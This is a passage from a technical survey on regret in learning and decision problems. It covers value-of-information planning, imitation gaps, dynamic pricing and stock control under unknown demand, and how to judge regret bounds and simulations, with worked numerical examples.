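E[best reward after the observation] − best reward without it − cost of the observation,

and makes the observation if the result is positive. In the door game, this is 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, so the player looks.

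The method fails when a single observation is worthless but several together are valuable. Suppose two covered coins replace the camera. The prize is behind the left door if the coins show the same side and behind the right door otherwise, and uncovering a coin costs 1. One coin leaves the odds at 50:50, so uncovering it has a net value of −1 and the player takes the safe payment of 6. Uncovering both would have earned 10 − 2 = 8.

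Weak evidence causes the same problem. If each look costs 0.1 and is right only 60% of the time, one look raises the value of the better-looking door to 6, no more than the safe payment, so the player doesn't look. But the majority of nine looks is right about 73% of the time, so a player who took nine looks and followed the majority would earn about 6.4. In both examples the loss per game is constant, so regret is linear.

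### Tree search with learned values

A planner can also search h steps ahead and use a learned estimate for everything after that. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, analyse this for a known model in which the planner sees the state. The estimates start at the highest possible values, and the planner lowers them for the states it visits. With S states and episodes of H rounds, total regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

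9 × S × H × (H − h)/h × log(3/δ),

however many episodes there are. For 100 states, 20 rounds and δ = 5%, the bound is about 1.4 million for a one-step search and 74,000 for a ten-step search. A deeper search takes more computation, which grows with the number of states the planner could reach in h steps.

Regret stays bounded only if the model and the updates are exact. Efroni and colleagues show that persistent errors in either can cause a loss that never disappears, so regret can become linear. In the door game, for example, if the learned value of standing at the doors is 10, as hindsight would suggest, a one-step search makes the same mistake as hindsight optimisation. A two-step search finds that each door is worth only 5. Efroni and colleagues also warn that Monte Carlo tree search, the more common alternative, can converge even more slowly than sampling actions uniformly at random.

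### Learning from a clairvoyant

Planning can also happen entirely before the run. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, trained robots to explore unknown places by imitating an oracle that can see the map. The robot visits a series of viewpoints and earns reward for each new piece of surface its sensor covers. When travel is limited, training repeats four steps:

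1. Draw a map from a training set.
2. Run a mixture of the current policy and the oracle up to a random point.
3. Take a random action, let the oracle finish the run, and record the reward from that action onwards.
4. Add the result to the data and retrain the policy to predict this reward from what the robot has seen.

After training, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If travel is unlimited, it learns to predict only the immediate reward.

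The best prediction is the oracle's average reward over all maps that fit what the robot has seen. Choudhury and colleagues call a policy that maximises this average a "hallucinating oracle". It is hindsight optimisation with the computation moved to training, so it has the same error. The error does less harm here because the robot is rewarded for seeing new surfaces, so actions that earn reward also tend to be informative.

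With unlimited travel, observations have diminishing returns: the expected gain from a viewpoint never increases as the robot observes more. The coins in the door game lack this property, since the second coin is valuable only after the first. Diminishing returns guarantee that the trained policy earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best policy's expected reward, minus the learning errors. Regret can still be linear under this guarantee. With limited travel, the guarantee doesn't hold, because the robot may have to pass uninformative viewpoints to reach a good one.

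Choudhury and colleagues compared the trained policies with rules that score viewpoints by expected information. In one test, robots chose 30 viewpoints from 300 on flat maps. One rule did better on maps with objects in parallel lines and another on maps with blocks scattered around the edge, but the trained policy beat both on both kinds. A policy trained on 100 simulated offices also learned to circle the desk in a scan of a real office. In a wider set of tests, with only ten test maps each, the trained policies won on most types of map. The exception was randomly scattered trees, which offer little pattern to learn.

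### When imitation makes no sense

Choudhury's robots learn how much reward follows each action. Many other systems copy the expert's actions directly, which ignores how much is at stake. Sinclair and colleagues give an example with two sailing routes:

| Wind | Probability | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |

A clairvoyant takes route 1 slightly more often than route 2. A sailor who copied its most frequent choice would always take route 1, and the trip would take 74.5 on average, compared with 26.5 on route 2.

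Copying also can't teach an action that the expert never needs. A clairvoyant in the door game never looks at the camera, so its imitator won't either. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar game with four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student can learn only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student can't tell which door that is, so it learns to pick among the three at random and averages −⅔, although it could have learned the code and received 1.

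Weihs and colleagues prove that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly takes each action with the teacher's average probability over all the states that look the same to the student. For example, suppose the goal is at one end of a corridor, ten steps to the left or right, and the student sees only one step ahead. The teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student wanders at random and needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A student that walked to one end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would need an average of 19.

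The imitation gap disappears if the teacher's actions depend only on what the student can see, and it is small if the student can nearly always work out what it can't see. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) show that the student's loss, as a share of the maximum reward, is at most twice the sum over rounds of the probability that its best guess of the state is wrong. If that probability is 0.1% in each of 50 rounds, the loss is at most 10%. In their tests with simulated walking robots, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. Training the teacher with extra noise could help the student, probably because the teacher's actions then differed less between similar states.

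### Closing the imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary policy to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student mainly imitates the teacher where these predictions are accurate and mainly learns from reward elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead gives the student prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring, so that it can compare exploring with imitating without access to the actual rewards.

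*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) changes the teacher instead, training it on a representation that contains only what the student's observations also reveal. In one test, the teacher sees all the cells around it and the student sees only three in front. A student trained by standard imitation reached the goal in 15% of runs, because it never learned to turn and look. Students trained with RAIL or from reward alone reached it every time. On a harder task with camera images, RAIL succeeded in 98% of runs and learning from reward alone in 78%. RAIL has no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does.

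The same problem affects AI models that answer questions about images. Developers train a model that sees the whole image to match a copy of itself that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant detail. Because the copy already has the crop, it answers confidently and never needs to zoom. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with four such methods and found that they agreed with false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. The original used its zoom tool on every question, but one of the trained models used it on only 7%.

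A student can close this gap by zooming in on its own image, which gives it the teacher's view. Dai and colleagues therefore train the model to zoom when its direct answers tend to be wrong, and reward it for choosing a region that overlaps the teacher's crop. The smaller of their two models used the zoom tool on 87% of questions, and its average accuracy on six tests was 5.5 points higher than with plain imitation.

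## Setting prices and stock levels when demand is unknown

A shop launching a product doesn't know the product's demand curve, D(p), which gives expected sales per period at price p. The model oracle knows the curve and always charges the price with the highest p × D(p). A path oracle would also know the most each customer will pay, and would charge that amount. If these amounts are evenly spread between $0 and $10, the path oracle earns an average of $5 per customer. The best single price, also $5, earns an average of $2.50 because half the customers refuse it. Regret against the path oracle is therefore linear, however well the shop learns the curve.

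Pricing research mostly uses the model oracle. In a 2003 paper, Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton compared sellers with the best single price. That paper founded the study of learning from posted prices, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) notes that regret against this benchmark is the amount a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance, for example through market research.

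### Uninformative prices

Suppose expected sales per period are either 10 − p or 15 − 2p. Both curves give 5 sales at a price of $5, so $5 is an "uninformative price". A seller who believes the first curve charges $5, which maximises p × (10 − p), and sells 5 units on average, as expected. If the second curve is correct, the best price is $3.75, which sells 7.5 units and earns $28.13 instead of $25. The seller loses about $3.13 per period, or $31,250 over 10,000 periods, and never sees any evidence of the mistake. Regret is linear, although charging any other price would have revealed the true curve.

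A seller who starts out unsure can get stuck too. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example in which each customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the price. The best prices under the two curves are 0.78 and 1.33. A "myopic" seller always charges the price with the highest expected profit under current beliefs. When the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, that price is 1, where the curves cross, so sales no longer change the belief. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can approach two thirds but never cross it. By their formula, a seller who starts at 50:50 always gets stuck if the second curve is true, and half the time if the first is. A stuck seller loses 6% to 8% of the best possible profit in every period.

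With only two candidate curves, the seller can solve this problem by keeping the price at least a fixed distance from 1. Every customer's decision then provides evidence about which curve is right, so the expected weight on the wrong curve falls exponentially and the total loss stays bounded. In simulations with 10,000 customers, the seller lost about as much as the oracle earns from 40 customers when the minimum distance was 0.05, and from about 7 customers when it was 0.2.

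Myopic pricing doesn't always fail. In a second example with S-shaped curves, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, so it never equals the uninformative price of 0.95.

### Why regret grows like √T

Most sellers have more than two candidate curves. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, study demand that is a straight line plus random noise, where the seller knows neither the line's height nor its slope. Many lines pass through any given point, so any price, including the best one, can be uninformative.

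Suppose the true demand curve is 10 − p. Charging 5 + d instead of the optimal $5 loses d² in expected revenue. A slightly steeper curve, with slope −(1 + δ), also predicts 5 sales at $5. At a price of 5 + d, the two curves' predictions differ by δ × d, so the evidence from one period is proportional to δ² × d². The seller's total regret, R, is the sum of d² over all periods, so the total evidence is proportional to δ² × R. The seller therefore can't reliably detect a difference of δ = 1/√R or less.

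The steeper curve has a lower best price, and a seller who doesn't notice the difference loses an amount proportional to δ² per period. With δ = 1/√R, the loss is about T/R over T periods. Either R or T/R must be at least √T, so every policy has regret of at least order √T under one of the two curves. This is the two-world argument, except that gathering evidence adds regret. *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions* (2016) describes a similar proof by Broder and Rusmevichientong, in which all the candidate curves cross at a price that is best for one of them. Keskin and Zeevi prove the √T bound for straight lines by directly measuring the information in the sales record.

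### Forcing prices to vary

The most obvious policy is to fit a line to past sales, charge the price that would be best if the line were correct, and repeat. In *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, den Boer and Zwart (2014) prove that, with positive probability, early sales push the price to the highest level allowed and it stays there even though the best price is lower. Regret then grows linearly. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report that found that myopic pricing was common in many industries and that pricing executives rarely experimented.

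Keskin and Zeevi show that any modified version of this policy has regret of at most order √T × log T if it meets two conditions after every t periods:

- The squared distances of past prices from their average add up to at least order √t.
- The squared distances from the prices that looked best at the time add up to at most order √t.

The first condition ensures that the seller gets enough information, and the second limits the regret from gathering it. A seller who experiments in a fixed share of periods meets the first condition but not the second, so their regret grows linearly.

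One policy that meets both conditions uses two test prices about √t times each in the first t periods. Another charges the price that looks best, but moves it further from the average of past prices if the two are too close. The minimum distance shrinks like t^(−1/4), so if it starts at $1, it is 32 cents in period 100 and 10 cents in period 10,000. For the curve 15 − 2p, charging 10 cents more or less than the best price loses only 2 cents of revenue per period. Over 10,000 periods, moving the price by up to the minimum distance each time would add at most about $400 to the regret of a seller who otherwise charged the best price, compared with a regret of $31,250 for the seller who is stuck at $5.

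den Boer and Zwart's *controlled-variance pricing* works in the same way. It forbids prices in a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices and slowly narrows the interval. The seller only needs to know the form of the relation between the price and the mean and variance of sales. A parameter α sets how fast the interval narrows, and regret is of order

T^α + T^(1−α) × log T.

The first term comes from the forced deviations and the second from errors in the estimated curve. The best choice would be α = ½, but the general proof requires a slightly larger value, so the regret is of order T^(1/2+δ) for any small δ above zero. In some cases, such as when the curve is a straight line and the noise is normally distributed, α = ½ is allowed and the regret is of order √T × log T.

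A shop that has charged the same price for years already knows its average sales at that price. Keskin and Zeevi show that this knowledge reduces the best possible growth rate of regret to log T, provided the old price isn't exactly the best one. Only the slope is unknown, and every other price gives information about it. As the seller approaches the best price, each sale keeps adding information at no extra loss. The seller still has to avoid returning to the old price. In a simulation, the regret of plain line-fitting grew linearly even with this knowledge.

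### When the shape of the curve is unknown

If the demand curve needn't be a straight line, the seller can choose K prices in advance and treat them as the actions of a bandit. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) reports that Kleinberg and Leighton obtained regret of order T^(2/3) for unlimited stock, with a nearly matching lower bound. If the K prices are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the nearest one below the best price loses at most 1/K per customer, because everyone who would have bought at the best price still buys. Choosing among K prices adds regret of about √(K × T). The sum T/K + √(K × T) is smallest when K is about T^(1/3), which gives T^(2/3).

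A smooth peak in revenue makes the problem easier, because a price that misses the peak by 1/K loses only about 1/K². With 10,000 customers, the seller then needs to test about 6 prices instead of 22. According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm has regret of order √(T × log T) under assumptions on the demand curve, and no algorithm can do better than order √T.

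The table sets all constants to one and omits logarithmic factors where the upper and lower bounds differ by them.

| What the seller knows about demand | Regret | At 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| It follows one of two given curves | Constant | 1 |
| Straight line, with sales at one price known | log T | 9 |
| Straight line | √T | 100 |
| Curve with a smooth revenue peak | √T | 100 |
| Nothing | T^(2/3) | 464 |

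A seller can also learn more from each customer. A customer who refuses a price of $5 reveals only that the product is worth less than $5 to them. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* studies two-option menus, where the customer's choice reveals more about this value, and finds that these menus can be as good as full feedback.

### Pricing a fixed stock

A seller with limited stock has to avoid running out too early. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units per period at price p, for 100 periods. The revenue-maximising price is $5, but with 300 units in stock, that price would sell everything in 60 periods. Charging $7 is better because it sells 3 units per period and uses up the stock exactly at the end. With 800 units, the best price is $5, and 300 units remain unsold. The best price is therefore the revenue-maximising price or the price that just sells the stock, whichever is higher.

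Besbes and Zeevi (2008), in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*, estimate both prices in a short test phase at the start of the season and charge the higher one for the rest. They measure regret as a share of the revenue from the average-demand plan. A longer test phase loses more revenue, a shorter one makes the estimates noisier, and testing too few prices may miss the best one. When stock and demand both grow in proportion to the market size n, and the seller knows nothing about the shape of the demand curve, balancing these three losses takes about n^(1/4) test prices and a test phase lasting about n^(−1/4) of the season. The share of revenue lost is then of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

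If the demand curve belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters, the seller needs only a few test prices, and the share of revenue lost falls to order n^(−1/3). With a single unknown parameter, it falls to n^(−1/2), which matches the lower bound. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the share is 10% when the family is unknown, 4.6% with a few unknown parameters and 1% with one. Besbes and Zeevi left open whether the first two rates could be improved, though their simulations closely followed all three. A seller who assumes the wrong family may settle on the wrong price.

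### Stock levels when lost sales go unseen

Stock levels can be uninformative too, because a shop that sells out usually doesn't know how much more it could have sold. Suppose a fishmonger's daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 kg. Each leftover kilogram costs $1, and each kilogram of unmet demand loses a profit of $3. The best stock level is the one that exceeds demand on three days out of four, which is 75 kg.

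A fishmonger who treats sales as demand may never learn that a stock of 60 kg is too small. With that stock, the shop sells out on 40% of days and records sales of 60 kg on each of them. The amount that covers three quarters of the recorded days is therefore 60 kg, which seems to confirm the choice. The shop loses an average of $4.50 a day compared with an oracle that knows the demand distribution, so its regret grows linearly.

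The fishmonger can avoid this by adjusting the stock based only on whether the shop sold out. If fish was left over, a slightly smaller stock would have saved $1 per kilogram. If the shop sold out, a slightly larger one would have earned $3 per kilogram. On average, these signals give the exact slope of the expected cost, even though the shop never observes unmet demand. The fishmonger can therefore use gradient descent, lowering the stock a little after a day with leftovers and raising it by three times as much after a sell-out.

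Regret is then of order √T in general, and of order log T if the density of demand never falls below some positive level. In the example, suppose the fishmonger lowers the stock level by 25/t kg or raises it by 75/t kg on day t, keeping it between 0 and 100 kg. The usual proof for gradient descent bounds the regret over 1,000 days by about $890, compared with $4,500 for a fishmonger who stays at 60 kg.

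This method doesn't work when the shop can only stock whole units, because selling the last unit doesn't show whether anyone wanted another. Suppose a baker can sell one or two large cakes a day, with the same costs per cake. Baking two is better if a second customer comes on more than a quarter of days. But a baker who makes one cake always sells it, and can only learn how often a second customer comes by baking two, which costs extra if demand is low.

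This has the same structure as the apple-tasting game, with baking a second cake in place of tasting an apple. If the second customer comes on 10% of days, baking two cakes loses $0.60 a day on average. By Lai and Robbins's argument, a baker who wants low regret at every level of demand must bake two cakes on at least about 14 × log T days, for a regret of about 8 × log T, or $76 over 10,000 days. In the worst case, when the true share is close to a quarter, regret grows as √T. If the baker recorded every disappointed customer, she would see all the demand, and regret would stay bounded for any fixed share other than a quarter.

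### An agent for an online florist

An online shop may have several such problems at once. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a florist that sells $50 bouquets, with 15 in stock for a season of 20 periods. In each period, the florist bids for clicks from a search engine and sets a discount for customers who also buy a $20 vase. The website shows how many bouquets are left, and customers are willing to pay more when few remain. The florist doesn't know how clicks respond to its bid, how much customers will pay or how much they differ from one another.

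The agent considers five possible values for each of these unknowns, which makes 125 possible markets. It works out the best plan for each market in advance. During the season it learns from clicks and purchases by posterior sampling, drawing a new market each period. The table gives total regret over 500 seasons. Over the same 500 seasons, the oracle would earn about $402,000 in the strong market.

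| Policy | Strong market | Average over markets |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses its current best estimates | $11 | $74 |
| Agent | $25 | $34 |
| Draws a market once per season | $37 | $109 |
| Best estimates plus random actions | $722 | $888 |
| Explore-then-commit | $1,175 | $1,574 |
| Q-learning | $49,456 | not reported |
| Bandit over 256 fixed bid–discount pairs | $63,190 | $72,905 |

The last two policies are model-free, meaning they learn from revenue alone, without a model of demand. Q-learning estimates the value of each action for every combination of stock and remaining time. After 500 seasons it still earned 9% less than the oracle, and it took 6,500 seasons to come within 5%. The agent learns much faster because each observation changes the probabilities of many candidate markets.

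The comparison favours the agent because its list included the true market and the simulation used the agent's own model of customers. When the true market lay between the listed ones, the agent kept losing $0.42 per season, or $0.10 with a list about seven times finer. In a harder test, the agent also had to learn how strongly the displayed stock affects customers, and its coarse list didn't include the true market. Its revenue settled at 90% of the oracle's, so its regret grew linearly.

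The policy that relies on its best estimates does well in the strong market because its plans include bids, which keep producing data. But a bid of zero is uninformative, and the florist still gets some visitors without paying, so a policy that wrongly bids zero gets no evidence of its mistake. Mohammadi tested this with a prior that gave only a 2% chance that clicks respond to bids. The policy never bid in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons each, and lost $465 per season, more than half of the oracle's revenue. With one draw per season, the first bid came after 51 seasons on average. The agent, with 20 draws per season, first bid after about three seasons and lost $2,004 in total.

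The agent records customers who wait for a bigger discount as lost sales, which lowers its estimate of demand. In a weak market with very patient customers, the agent earned 80% of what an oracle could earn from customers who never wait. Keeping the discount fixed within each season removed the reason to wait and raised this to 94%. If nobody waits, however, the fixed discount gives up about 6% of revenue in that market.

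### Introducing new products

The florist always sells the same two products, but an online marketplace also has to decide which new ones to show. In *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions*, Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026) assume that nobody knows a new product's quality until the first buyer leaves a review. The marketplace can show c products at a time and earns the same from each sale. In their *multinomial logit* model, every product has a weight, leaving without buying has weight 1, and a customer chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight.

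Baek and colleagues prove that it is always better to show the new product with the c − 1 most popular existing products, even though showing it alone gets the first review soonest. Suppose the new product has a weight of ½ before its first review. On average, two customers leave without buying anything before someone buys the new product, whatever else is on the page. When popular products are also shown, additional customers buy those in the meantime, which delays the review but brings in revenue.

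For example, suppose c = 3, each existing product has weight 2, and the new product's weight turns out to be 4. The oracle sells to 8 out of 9 customers. Showing the new product alone takes 3 customers on average and has a regret of 1.67 sales. Showing it with two existing products takes 11 customers but has a regret of only 0.78 sales.

When there are several new products, the best number to show at once increases with their chance of being better than the existing ones, but doesn't depend on how likely customers are to buy them before the first review. Upper confidence bounds show too many new products and posterior sampling shows too few, and either can have regret arbitrarily many times the minimum. The main results are for the case where one review reveals a product's quality exactly, so the best policy's total regret is finite even over an infinite run.

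### Experiments before choosing a range

A supermarket can't rearrange its shelves for every customer, so *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni, 2026) studies a retailer that may test one or a few product ranges before making a final choice. The retailer knows the revenue from each product but not the weights that customers give them. Adding a cheap product can reduce revenue, because it may attract customers who would otherwise have bought an expensive one. Regret here is the expected loss per customer from the final range, in the worst case over all possible weights.

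Without any data, the best choice is to offer every product that earns more than half as much as the most expensive one, which keeps regret to at most half of the highest revenue. Showing a test selection of products to a single customer lowers this limit to 8/23 of the highest revenue, or about 35%. The best policy depends only on whether the customer bought anything, not on which product.

If the retailer shows one test range to many customers, it can calculate the remaining regret by placing the revenues and zero on a line and dividing them into three consecutive groups so that the widest group is as narrow as possible. The regret is the width of that widest group. For products that earn $100, $90, $40 and $35, the groups are $100 and $90, $40 and $35, and zero alone, so the regret is $10. Without a test, there are only two groups and the regret is $40.

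The test range in this example is the two expensive products. The retailer keeps only these if at least 39% of customers buy one, and otherwise adds the two cheaper ones. With 100 test customers, the regret is at most $15.

Testing more customers can't reduce the worst-case regret below $10, because one product may be so popular that hardly any test customer shows how the others compare. For any fixed set of weights, a retailer could find the best choice by testing the full range on enough customers, but the number required depends on the weights and has no upper limit. A retailer that keeps the chosen range for T customers can therefore have regret that grows linearly with T, however large the single test was. Each additional test range allows one more group, and a retailer with n products needs n − 1 suitable test ranges for the worst-case regret to approach zero as the number of test customers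 grows.

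## Judging a finite-sample guarantee

The growth rates for pricing and stock control leave out constants, but a shop choosing a policy needs to know how much it could lose with its own number of customers. A bound is useful for this only if its conditions match the shop's problem and its constants are small enough.

### Five checks

It saves work to make the checks in this order, because small constants are worth nothing if the oracle or the environments are wrong.

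1. *Which oracle?* The UCB1 bound limits regret against the model oracle, so it gives no guarantee against a path oracle.
2. *Which environments?* Auer and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an action's expected reward stays the same whatever it has paid before. The rewards of different actions may depend on one another.
3. *Is T known?* UCB1 doesn't use T. Explore-then-commit does, so its bound applies only at the horizon for which the player chose the number of trials. The Lai–Robbins limit holds only as T grows indefinitely.
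4. *Expectation or high probability?* A policy with low expected regret may still do terribly in a few runs. A high-probability bound limits regret in all but a stated share of runs.
5. *Which constants?* Put in the actual numbers and compare the result with the regret of a player who learns nothing.

### One bound in numbers

Suppose two coins land heads 50% and 60% of the time, each head gives a reward of 1, and T = 10,000. The gap is 0.1, so the UCB1 bound is 8 × log(10,000)/0.1 plus 0.4, or about 737.

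| Quantity | Regret at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| UCB1 bound that holds for any gap | Over 2,400 |
| Always tossing the worse coin | 1,000 |
| UCB1 bound for a gap of 0.1 | 737 |
| Picking a coin at random each time | 500 |
| UCB1's regret, rough estimate | 88 |
| Lai–Robbins expression | 45 |

The bound is below the trivial limit of 1,000, but picking at random in every round gives lower regret than the bound guarantees. The bound falls below the trivial limit only after about 7,100 rounds, and below the regret of random picking only after about 15,400. At 10,000 rounds, it exceeds the trivial limit for any gap smaller than 0.086.

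UCB1 itself does much better than its bound. It keeps the two coins' indices roughly equal, so if both averages are close to the true means, the number n of tosses of the worse coin satisfies

0.5 + √(2 × log T/n) = 0.6 + √(2 × log T/(T − n)).

This gives n = 877 and a regret of about 88. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of UCB1's regret, and comparing two policies by their bounds may only show which has the tighter proof.

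The Lai–Robbins figure of 45 isn't a lower bound at this horizon either. Below about 275 rounds, the same expression exceeds the regret of always tossing the worse coin, which is impossible for a lower bound.

Bounds with better rates need the same scrutiny, because their constants may be larger. Auer and Ortner's *UCB Revisited* modifies the policy and replaces log T with log(TΔ²) in the bound, where Δ is the gap. In the example this halves the logarithm, from 9.2 to 4.6, so the new bound is lower only if its constant is less than twice the old one. Auer and colleagues' UCB2 policy can reduce the factor in the leading term from 8 to just over ½, but another constant in its bound grows without limit as the factor approaches ½.

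### Rare runs with very large regret

A policy can have very low expected regret and still occasionally choose the wrong action for almost the whole run. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that this happens to every policy that reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, including KL-UCB and the usual forms of posterior sampling.

In the two-coin example, KL-UCB rates each coin at the highest probability of heads that its record doesn't rule out. If the better coin lands tails on all of its first m tosses, its rating climbs back to ½ only around round 2^m, and the player tosses the worse coin until then. Each further tail has a probability of only 0.4 but doubles the wait. Thirteen tails have a probability of about 7 in a million, and they keep the player on the worse coin for about 8,000 rounds, for a regret of about 800. In general, the probability of more than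 x tosses of the worse coin falls roughly like 1/x^1.32.

The opposite mistake is far less likely, because the worse coin would have to keep landing heads too often for thousands of tosses.

With normally distributed rewards, the probability of making more than x bad choices falls only like 1/x. If it were exactly 1/x, runs with 1,000 to 10,000 bad choices would add as much to expected regret as runs with 100 to 1,000. The average squared regret then grows almost as fast as T, although the average regret grows like log T. Fan and Glynn's simulations match these predictions at horizons of only a few thousand rounds.

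### What a safer tail costs

Exploring more makes disastrous runs rarer. Fan and Glynn multiply the amount of exploration by 1 + b, which multiplies long-run expected regret by the same factor and changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/x to 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, expected regret doubles, but the probability of more than 1,000 bad choices falls from about one in a thousand to one in a million, ignoring constants. That seems worthwhile for anyone who will run the policy only once.

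UCB1 already makes this trade, since some of its seemingly wasteful exploration reduces the chance of very large regret. By Fan and Glynn's formulas, its bonus corresponds to b = 3 for rewards between 0 and 1. Its long-run regret on the two coins is about 20 × log T, four times the Lai–Robbins limit, but the tail of its regret distribution falls at least as fast as 1/x⁴.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) show in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* that a policy can have much lighter regret tails if its regret in each fixed environment is allowed to grow like T^β instead of log T. The probability of regret above x can then fall to about exp(−T^β) when the policy knows T, but only to about exp(−x^β) when it doesn't. For β = 0.2, a million rounds and x = 10,000, these probabilities are about 1 in 8 million and 1 in 550, with constants set to one. Knowing T can therefore greatly reduce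 the probability of large regret even where it hardly affects expected regret. In exchange for the lighter tails, the bound on expected regret gains a factor of T^β, which is 16 here.

### When the model class is wrong

A guarantee can also fail because the environment isn't in the set it covers. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with a variance of 1. Fan and Glynn show that if the true variance is 2, expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T instead of log T, and if it is 4, at least about as fast as T^(3/4). Correlation over time has a similar effect even when the variance is right. If each reward has a correlation of ½ with the previous reward from the same action, regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3). Extra exploration helps here too, since a policy with b = 1 keeps its logarithmic regret for variances up to twice the assumed one.

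Errors in the means can bring back a fully linear term. In a linear bandit, the player assumes that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Suppose the true means differ from any such sum by up to ε. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), regret is then of order

d × √T + ε × √d × T,

up to logarithmic factors, and in one such setting a term of order ε × T is unavoidable. The reason is that the player may discard the best action for one that fits the features better. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that the action it keeps can be worse by up to order ε × √d, and more data won't correct this.

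With ten features, an error of 0.01 and constants set to one, the learning term is 1,000 and the error term is 316 at 10,000 rounds. At a million rounds, they are 10,000 and about 31,600. A player who ignored the features and treated 1,000 actions as unrelated would have regret of about √(1,000 × T), which is also about 31,600 at a million rounds but has no term that grows linearly with T. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes an algorithm that can switch between the two approaches.

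The way T enters the error term is worth checking. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) prints the term as ε × √(dT), which is almost certainly a misprint and would give about 32 at a million rounds instead of 31,600.

A wrong model still ranks the best action first if it has no error for that action and its error for each other action is smaller than that action's gap from the best. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* reports that regret can stay sublinear when the gaps limit the errors in this way. A pricing model may therefore be badly wrong about prices that earn much less than the best one, as long as it is accurate near the best one.

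### Measuring regret by simulation

When a bound is too loose to use, simulation can give a better estimate:

1. Choose several environments, including some with small gaps and some that break the model's assumptions.
2. Run the policy and the oracle on the same random numbers.
3. Repeat this many times, and report the average regret with a confidence interval, as well as the worst runs.
4. Double T and start again. If the policy uses T as an input, give it the new value.
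5. Divide the new average regret by the old one.

Using the same random numbers for the player and the oracle removes most of the luck from the comparison. Suppose a player tosses the worse coin 877 times in 10,000 rounds. With separate random numbers, the difference between the oracle's reward and the player's has a standard deviation of about 70, nearly as much as the regret itself. Suppose instead that each round uses one random number between 0 and 1, and a coin lands heads if that number is below its probability of heads. The two rewards then differ only in rounds where the player tosses the worse coin, and the standard deviation falls to about 9. If the means are known, as they can be in a simulation, adding up the gaps of the actions taken removes this noise entirely. Against a path oracle, the policy and the oracle must face the same arrivals.

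The ratio in the last step indicates the growth rate:

| Growth of regret | Ratio when T doubles |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2 |
| T^(2/3) | 1.59 |
| √T | 1.41 |
| log T, from T = 10,000 | 1.08 |
| Constant | 1 |

If each average has an independent error of 10%, a true ratio of 1.41 can easily come out between 1.2 and 1.6, so the test needs many runs or several doublings.

### How short runs mislead

Short runs can make a good policy look bad. The table applies the rough calculation for UCB1 and the two coins at different horizons.

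| T | Regret at T | Regret at 2T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 39 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 113 | 1.29 |
| 100,000 | 173 | 198 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 249 | 269 | 1.08 |

UCB1's regret is logarithmic here, but it looks nearly linear at 100 rounds and like T^(2/3) at 1,000, because the player hasn't yet had time to tell the coins apart.

A linear term can also be hard to detect in short runs. For the linear bandit with an error of 0.01, the ratio is about 1.55 at 10,000 rounds and 1.86 at a million. Someone who stopped at 10,000 might attribute the excess over 1.41 to logarithmic factors.

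Using too few runs causes a different problem, because they usually miss the rare cases where regret is very large. Auer and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each, which was enough to compare typical behaviour. But an event with a 3% chance of happening in each run has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. If that event adds 1,000 to a run's regret, it adds 30 to expected regret, two thirds of the Lai–Robbins figure for the two coins.

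Tuning a policy on the test environment can also make its results misleading. In the same experiments, a version of ε-greedy with a shrinking ε nearly always did best when it was tuned for the coins being tested. Its performance usually dropped quickly with other settings, and with too little exploration its regret grew linearly. A shop that doesn't know its demand curve can't tune a policy this way.

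### Charging the oracle for its foresight

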